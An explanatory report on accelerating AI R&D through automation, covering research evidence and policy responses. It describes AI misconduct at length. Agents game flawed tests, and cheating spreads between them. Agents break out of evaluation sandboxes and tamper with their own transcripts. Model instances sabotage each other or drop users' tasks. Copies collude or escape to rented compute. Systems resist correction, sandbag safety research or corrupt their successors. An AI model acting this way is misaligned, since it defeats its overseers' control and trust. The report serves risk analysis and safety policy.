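The Anthropic employees whom METR interviewed described similar limits. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but some researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's detailed analysis of bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic removed.

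Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed a larger group of 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They published the results in March 2026 as *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen of the researchers expected AI to become good at programming first and then take on more and more of the research. In the first stage, AI would speed up everyone's work, but the need for human oversight would limit the pace. One professor expected that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would eventually try to remove them from the process for that reason.

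Anthropic expects human code review to limit its progress if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Computing power came up in ten of the 25 interviews, usually as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might produce research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would lose money by selling that computing power for much less than $1 million.

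The interviewees disagreed about what would follow, and researchers at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of them because they had written about self-improving AI, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how many researchers accept them. The participants who mentioned task length said AI systems could then handle programming tasks of one or two hours, and they looked ahead to research projects of 40 hours or more. By spring 2026, METR had measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on software tasks.

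### More copies or better models?

Copying alone cannot explain the acceleration. Anthropic could have run as many copies of its 2024 models as its chips allowed, yet code per engineer stayed flat through that year. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Claude's rising speedups on the training-code test also show that the models themselves improved greatly.

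But better models make extra copies more useful. An engineer who has to correct an agent every few minutes can supervise only one or two. Once agents can work for hours without help, the same engineer can start several and check the results later. Suppose a new model makes each agent three times as productive and also lets the engineer run four agents instead of one. With a duplication penalty λ of 0.5, four agents do twice as much as one, so total output rises sixfold. A single agent using the new model would have given a threefold gain, while three more copies of the old model might have given nothing because nobody had time to supervise them. There is no single correct way to divide the sixfold gain between the better model and the extra copies.

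We can't tell the number of copies from the estimates of research labor either. Cotra explains that with a tenfold gain, researchers work as if they had ten days for each day that passes. This is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers. To match it, a company would need 100 times as many people if λ is 0.5, or about 22 times as many if λ is 0.75. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

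These effects are hard to separate in the published data because several things changed at once. Over the same months, Anthropic's models improved, its staff used them more, and the company may have given its researchers more chips. OpenAI's figures come closest to measuring the effect of quantity alone, but the models that produced the extra tokens had presumably improved too.

A company could test separately how much better models and more copies each contribute, since it still has the weights of its older models. It could give some teams the newest model and others last year's, then limit half the teams in each group to one agent at a time and let the rest run as many as they like. Every team would need the same amount of compute for experiments. If running many agents helped only the teams with the newest model, that would show that the extra copies became useful because the model improved.

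## What risks come from running many copies of one system?

Copying a good AI researcher also copies its faults. If a company tests one instance of a model and then starts 10,000, all of them will have any fault that the test missed. Ten thousand people would have faults too, but not all the same ones, so they could catch many of each other's mistakes.

### Why a second copy may miss the same error

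Suppose some research code contains 1,000 errors and a reviewer misses 200 of them. If a second reviewer is equally good and the two miss errors independently, only about 40 get past both. Now suppose both reviewers are copies of one model with a blind spot that covers 100 of the errors. Each copy misses those 100 and a random 100 of the other 900, so a single copy still misses 200. Two copies together miss about 111, and adding more soon stops helping because they all miss the same 100.

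| Reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 100 |

In this example the correlation between two copies' misses is 0.44, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Even different models can come close to that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies answer questions about what a sentence implies, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

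n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. Nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, against about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are defensible answers, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

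Copies of one model probably share more mistakes than different models do. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 43% of them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also could not check the Claude records against the model's original output, so this is weak evidence.

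Mixing models helps only up to a point. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. A laboratory gains more independence by checking work in a different way, such as running the code or repeating the experiment.

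### Many agents making the same decision

Similar agents can also cause trouble by all doing the same reasonable thing at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents building a game, 18 of which independently gave their branch of the code the same name. That was only an inconvenience, but in another experiment, agents sharing a system that could run a limited number of jobs flooded it with repeated requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A laboratory's research agents could waste scarce experiment compute in much the same way.

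Giving copies different information doesn't guarantee that they will correct each other. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents so that the evidence they had in common pointed to the wrong choice. To get the right answer, an agent with an important fact had to mention it, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

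Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all run the same model.

### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how it spreads. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test and an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

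Most of the agents ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. Only 7% of them cheated when working alone. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which the system had marked as accepted or rejected. When the file contained only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% when it contained an accepted cheat.

Cheating can spread between agents even when a reviewer rejects it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that even a rejected one shows other agents how to pass the test.

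Cheating could also carry over to later tasks. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting an agent from the original weights may therefore remove most of the effect, which is easier than retraining a person with bad habits.

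Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents who cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may come from differences between problems, since no agents cheated on the second problem. The experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence of cause and effect.

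Results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A team of its copies would have been honest too, since copying can spread a good disposition as reliably as a bad one. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a developer cannot assume a model that behaves well in one setting will behave well in another.

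Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labeled the cheat, compared with 82% if the system had accepted it. This may help explain why warnings failed at Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference, where the proof checker had already accepted the false proofs. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents have a way to reverse an acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

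A laboratory could prevent this kind of spread by keeping its agents apart, but would lose the advantage that Wang and colleagues found in teams that share notes. The rates in Vaid's experiments may also be higher than a laboratory would see, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and no honest solution could pass.

### Could copies cooperate better than people?

People in large groups often fail to act together even when they all want the same result. Sotala explains this with the economist Mancur Olson's account of free riding. One person's contribution makes almost no difference, and everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Digital minds might not have this problem, because their makers could build them without self-interest, especially if losing one copy would not threaten the group's purpose. Copies with a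 single set of goals could then cooperate without needing contracts or enforcement.

Copies of one system would work very well together on research, but they would be dangerous if their goals conflicted with the developer's. A large human conspiracy is hard to keep secret because any member might report it. If each of 100 people independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.6%. If 100 copies would all make the same choice, and the chance that they report it is also 5%, the chance that none of them does is 95%. Using some of the copies to watch the others would then add very little protection.

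Shulman suggested that a government with uploads that cooperated this well could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal mind, and perhaps assign a copy to watch every resident. This could make a dictatorship permanent or protect a liberal constitution. Rival states could also enforce treaties by contributing copies to joint inspection teams. They would regularly restore these copies to an earlier saved state so that the inspectors could not use what they had learned to plan an attack.

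One objection is that copies change as their experiences differ. Shulman answers that members of the group could agree to be deleted after a short time, before their values drifted, and be replaced by fresh copies. This would suit short tasks better than research, because an agent that has worked on a problem for weeks is valuable for what it has learned. Saving a new snapshot would keep that knowledge but might also preserve a change in the agent's aims.

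Copies may have different aims even at the start. If each copy wants to keep itself running, their goals are worded the same, but each is about a different copy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both are satisfied whenever either succeeds, they behave like one agent, and only punishing both will work. The paper therefore argues that the law should group AI systems by their goals instead of counting models or instances.

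*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists several things that a model's "I" could refer to, including its weights, a single running instance and a goal. A model that identified with its weights would regard every copy as itself, while one that identified with an instance would regard the other copies as different individuals.

Experiments show that copies of a model can come into conflict even though their weights are identical. Anthropic asked three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging each other's work and locking each other out. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

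A truce between agents is not always what their users want. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The agents cooperated well, but they decided for themselves which of the conflicting human instructions to follow.

Similarity can help or harm cooperation in games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling a model how similar the other players are can lead it to cooperate, though models struggle when there is more than one other player. The chance that all the others make the same choice as you falls as the group grows. If two others each have an independent 50% chance of matching you, both will match 25% of the time. With 100 others at 99% each, all of them will match 37% of the time.

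In Anthropic's pricing game, where each agent was supposed to maximize its own profit, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do best jointly by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the others, the agents all betrayed each other at once and earned less. Copying alone will therefore not produce the perfect cooperation Sotala describes, though digital minds could possibly be designed for it.

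### Copies outside the developer's control

A developer can switch off copies running on its own chips, but not a copy running on somebody else's. The weights are easy to move, but the copy also needs hardware to run on, which is harder to get. Sotala compares hardware to the food and medicine that limit a human population, and suggests that a digital mind could buy computing power, perhaps through a front company, or get it by hacking.

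According to Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6's weights need the memory of three GB200 chips, which would also have room for about 200 instances that each work from 8,000 tokens of text, or 13 that each work from 128,000. A small group of escaped copies could therefore run on a few rented chips, and the rental might look like any other customer's order. The 860,000 research agents in the earlier example would need about 17,000 chips running all the time. Escaped copies would have great difficulty getting that many unnoticed, so they would probably do far less AI research than the copies still working for the developer.

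A test of self-replication needs to cover four steps: the system has to get hold of its weights, find computers that can run them, start the copy, and keep it running when people try to remove it. A system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete all four only 41% of the time. If the testers leave the weights within reach and supply an empty computer, success shows that the system can install software, but not that it could escape from a well-guarded data center. If they tell the system to copy itself, the test also can't show whether it would try to do so on its own.

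Agents have already broken out of tests together. In July 2026, agents in cybersecurity evaluations reached the public internet and got into real systems, including some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) summarizes the companies' accounts. OpenAI reported that the agents had been looking for solutions to the test problems and had communicated through unintended channels. Hugging Face described a coherent campaign that crossed several security boundaries.

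According to OpenAI's account, the agents used what they found to do better on the test. The incident is evidence that agents can work together to get past containment, but not that they wanted to replicate or could have survived outside. It also suggests why the number of agents matters. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 agents trying independently will succeed. If the agents can communicate, the others can then use the same route.

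### If copied minds have interests or votes

Copying would raise a different problem if digital minds could be harmed or had a right to take part in politics. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) assumes that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and asks what would happen if such minds had the same moral status as people. Suppose a city of a million people pays everyone a basic income of $20,000 a year. If nine million digital residents gained an equal claim to the same fund, each payment would fall to $2,000, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on comfortably but not enough for a person. The digital residents would also have nine-tenths of the votes.

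Refusing to count digital copies as voters could be a serious injustice, but counting them by the usual rules would let anyone with enough hardware create a majority. Shulman and Bostrom propose asking what rules we would accept if humans could duplicate themselves. We might require people to set aside money for their copies' needs before making them, or to share their own vote with their copies. Applying the same rules to digital minds would then not single them out unfairly. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later add that some digital minds may be so unlike people that current human norms would not always suit them.

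Deleting copies would be a moral problem too. Shulman's method of replacing tired workers with fresh copies might end an enormous number of short lives that could have been much longer. How bad this would be depends partly on whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one, a question Shulman and Bostrom leave open.

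## What risks come from self-modification and from speed?

A developer's safety tests apply only to the version of a system that took them. If the system later rewrites part of itself or trains a replacement, the new version may have different goals as well as different abilities. (A system's goals, in this sense, are the results it steers towards, whether or not it feels anything about them.)

### How goals could change

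In wireheading, a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. Sotala gives the example of an upload that cannot bear the deaths of its friends and edits itself to believe they are still alive. An AI system trying to raise a measure of its research output could similarly edit the program that calculates the measure. Sotala warns that a mind in this state may no longer want to repair itself, since by its altered standard nothing is wrong.

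Goals could also drift through many small edits, and a developer who compares each version only with the one before could easily miss it. Suppose the developer accepts any version that behaves differently from its parent in at most 1% of test cases. After 50 accepted versions, the system could behave differently from the original in half of the cases. Comparing each version with the original would catch this, but the original provides no baseline for tasks it couldn't do.

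Selecting agents with flawed tests could change their goals faster. A developer might generate 1,000 modified versions of a research agent, ten of which cheat well enough to get a perfect score. If the testers catch nine of the ten, the last one still outscores every honest version, and the developer builds the next generation from it.

Today's systems exploit flawed tests, as Vaid's experiments on cheating showed. There is much less evidence for wireheading and slow drift. The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems edit their scaffolds but not their weights, so experiments with them provide little evidence about how goals would change in a system that kept retraining itself.

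### Would a capable system protect its own goals?

A sufficiently capable system might prevent such changes itself. Suppose a system aims to cure diseases and could replace itself with a faster version that aims only to publish papers. It can predict that the faster version would cure fewer diseases, and it would reject the replacement because it judges that outcome by its present goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, since a system will usually achieve less of its goal if its successor pursues a different one.

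Schmidhuber's Gödel machine follows this rule exactly, because it uses its current utility function to judge every rewrite. Sotala suggests that a mind could use proofs, or tests on modified copies, to check that a change leaves its goals intact. Neither method would be reliable for today's networks. Nobody understands the weights well enough to write such a proof, and a system testing its copies could miss the same drift a developer would miss. The argument also assumes that the system has settled goals, which a model whose behavior depends heavily on its instructions may not have.

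Even if a system did protect its goals, this would help people only if the goals were good. A system with a harmful goal would have the same reason to resist correction by its developers. Sotala sees a strong possibility that only a very narrow range of goals would lead to results that people want. If so, a developer will probably get something wrong at first, and should prefer a system that accepts correction to one that guards its goals. But a thief or a careless engineer could change the goals of a system that accepts correction as easily as the developer could.

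### Corrupted successors

A developer that finds a fault in a model can withdraw every copy, but by then the model may have helped build its successor. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could allow a single unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, to deliberately corrupt all later ones. If AI systems write the training data, grade the answers and monitor the training runs, an unaligned system could covertly pass its own goals to the next model, which could then do the same to its successor. Fist and Khan add in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that such a system could undermine the safeguards that developers plan for new models.

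Successors could also go wrong without sabotage. Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as those models build later ones, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one of every 10,000 tasks. After ten generations, that rate would rise to about one in ten if it doubled each time, or fall to about one in ten million if it halved. Anthropic thinks well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, but warns that developers may be unable to build the tools they need to tell whether misalignment is growing or shrinking.

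Ord also worries that a large jump in ability between models would remove the chance to correct faults early. When abilities grow gradually, people can see a fault in a system that can do only limited harm, and correct it before building a stronger one.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is an example of learning from a weaker system. OpenAI responded by isolating its research systems more strictly, removing shared services that might be vulnerable and monitoring many more training runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A much more capable group of agents might have done more damage before anyone noticed, or hidden the break-in entirely.

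Chan and colleagues report that the agents in that incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which is evidence that AI systems can interfere with the records people use to oversee them. But the corruption of successors is still conjecture, since neither Chan and colleagues nor Ord gives an example.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had severe misalignment that was both widespread and undetected. It based this partly on its experience with earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests. It also acknowledged that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Experience with earlier models is weaker evidence when the jumps between models are larger.

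### Oversight by people

Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Suppose engineers once read every change, and AI now produces eight times as much code. Even if AI tools let the engineers read twice as fast, they can read only a quarter of it. The company must then slow down, have people check only a sample, or rely on AI to review the rest.

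Chan and colleagues warn that people who are less involved in AI research may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. If a company then brought people back after an accident, few of them might still understand the system.

OpenAI relies increasingly on automated monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more expensive AI investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, they must pause the work.

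An agent writing 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 tokens in an hour, which is about half a day of human thought by Epoch AI's conversion. A group of roughly 1,200 agents, the number involved in the Hugging Face incident, could therefore do the equivalent of more than 600 days of human thinking before a one-hour deadline for a pause.

The investigators also read the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to minimize the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

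### Slow institutions and growing leads

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act. If AI progresses at twice its old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after what would once have been four years of progress.

Faster research would speed up some defenses more than others. Chan and colleagues expect that in cybersecurity, AI could help attackers and defenders at similar speeds. Biological threats are harder to defend against. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

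The same researchers give reasons why society might have more time. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general. Even a generally superhuman system might have to wait for physical experiments, specialized materials and regulatory approval before its ideas had much effect.

Faster progress also makes a lead more valuable. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Rivals could narrow the gap by copying the leader's methods or stealing its weights.

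A similar gap could open between a company and the public. Fist and Khan write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. During a rapid acceleration, that delay could give one company a large advantage in hacking, persuasion or business, though they call this concern speculative. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to attack first.

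### Could copies do the safety research?

A company that can run 100,000 AI researchers to make its models more capable can also assign some of them to make the models safer. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervision, agents have already made progress on a well-defined safety problem. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve along with the models.

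For this to work, safety research needs enough computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 4% for other research, including safety. Under the paper's proposed reallocation, those shares become 19% and 11%, and the company uses most of the rest to serve customers.

Safety researchers also need ways to check their results. They could score the weak-supervision experiment against known correct answers, but it is much harder to check whether a new model will remain honest when its work is too difficult for people to judge.

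Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) notes that problems involving large groups of agents, long tasks or lasting memory are harder to find in short tests. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for a month, the test would still take a month even if a thousand copies ran it at once. If AI research were moving ten times as fast as today, the rest of the field would make ten months of progress at today's pace during that month.

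Finally, the copies have to be trustworthy. A misaligned model might deliberately do poor safety research, a form of sandbagging. Anthropic's risk report assesses this threat and concludes that the company would probably limit the harm. People could check the work of early AIs that do safety research and use the results to make the next ones more reliable, but only if capabilities did not advance too far in the meantime.

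Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026) doubts that this would happen quickly enough. Lifland thinks that the companies' plans for automating safety research are vague, and that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up safety research as a whole, so there is little direct evidence for either this view or the companies' optimism.

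### Measuring automation and setting thresholds

Governments can't respond to an acceleration they don't know about. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they oversee their internal systems. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

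A company that watched only for full automation of AI research could miss much of the acceleration. METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

Anthropic's current safety policy covers both cases. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets the policy's threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. In that case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

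On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company reached this decision by considering how fast its work was advancing overall and what it forecast for later models, not by observing its current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

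By the time an acceleration shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is over, but a company that acts on forecasts can prepare sooner. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were also among the material it removed from METR's assessment.

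Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behavior by people and AI systems, and testing models' alignment systematically. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

### Pauses and speed limits

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards. The company cited the incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities.

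These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its own work when it sees a specific danger. But OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Amodei then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

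In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that, as a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh's *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Amodei also wants laws requiring risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators with the same access as employees, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

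A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, if each new model needs the help of the one before. The table assumes that the rest of the cycle takes no time. It includes a nine-month waiting period, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested. The last column uses six generations, the number that Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes in arguing that 14 days is far too short.

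| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Most generations in a year | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | 12 months |
| 90 days | 4 | 18 months |
| 9 months | 1 | 4.5 years |

The actual delay would be shorter, because the company could continue its research with older models while it waited. A waiting period also doesn't limit how much more capable each new model can be, so it gives people more time to study a large jump but doesn't prevent one. Ord also mentions other options, including a limit on the monthly increase in capability, compulsory pauses at certain capability levels, meaningful human control and bans on some methods of self-improvement.

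The proposal by annawang would make a waiting period easier to check. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might grow to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to help stop a harmful model.

Larsen and Dean would instead limit how much computing power a company can devote to making AI more capable, and have independent auditors check how it uses its chips. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more lasting system. Fist and Khan argue that limits on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies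 could move people and chips to safety research and to useful applications in other fields.

### Verification and the cost of going first

Any such limit has to apply to work that outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic observes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that chips and data centers have many other uses. A company or country that continued in secret while others paused could take the lead. Inspection systems for nuclear missiles took decades to build. An agreement on AI would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

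A company that slows down alone bears all of the disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit. Anthropic says a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who is in front, and that it expects it would slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as claiming in its securities filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Such a claim gives investors a reason to oppose the restriction that Amodei is asking for.

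Some objections concern the policy itself. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it, and fears that politicians will eventually rush to adopt a flawed version. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse poorly written rules to slow every company except its favorite. Other critics doubt that there is an emergency. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, one argues that more AI-written code shows only that the technology is helpful.

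Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. They are answering a frequent objection from American companies that restrictions would let China overtake them. This effect would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down first but not remove it, since Chinese developers also do their own research. Lifland expects that a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small would outlast the American lead, so it would probably need China's agreement.
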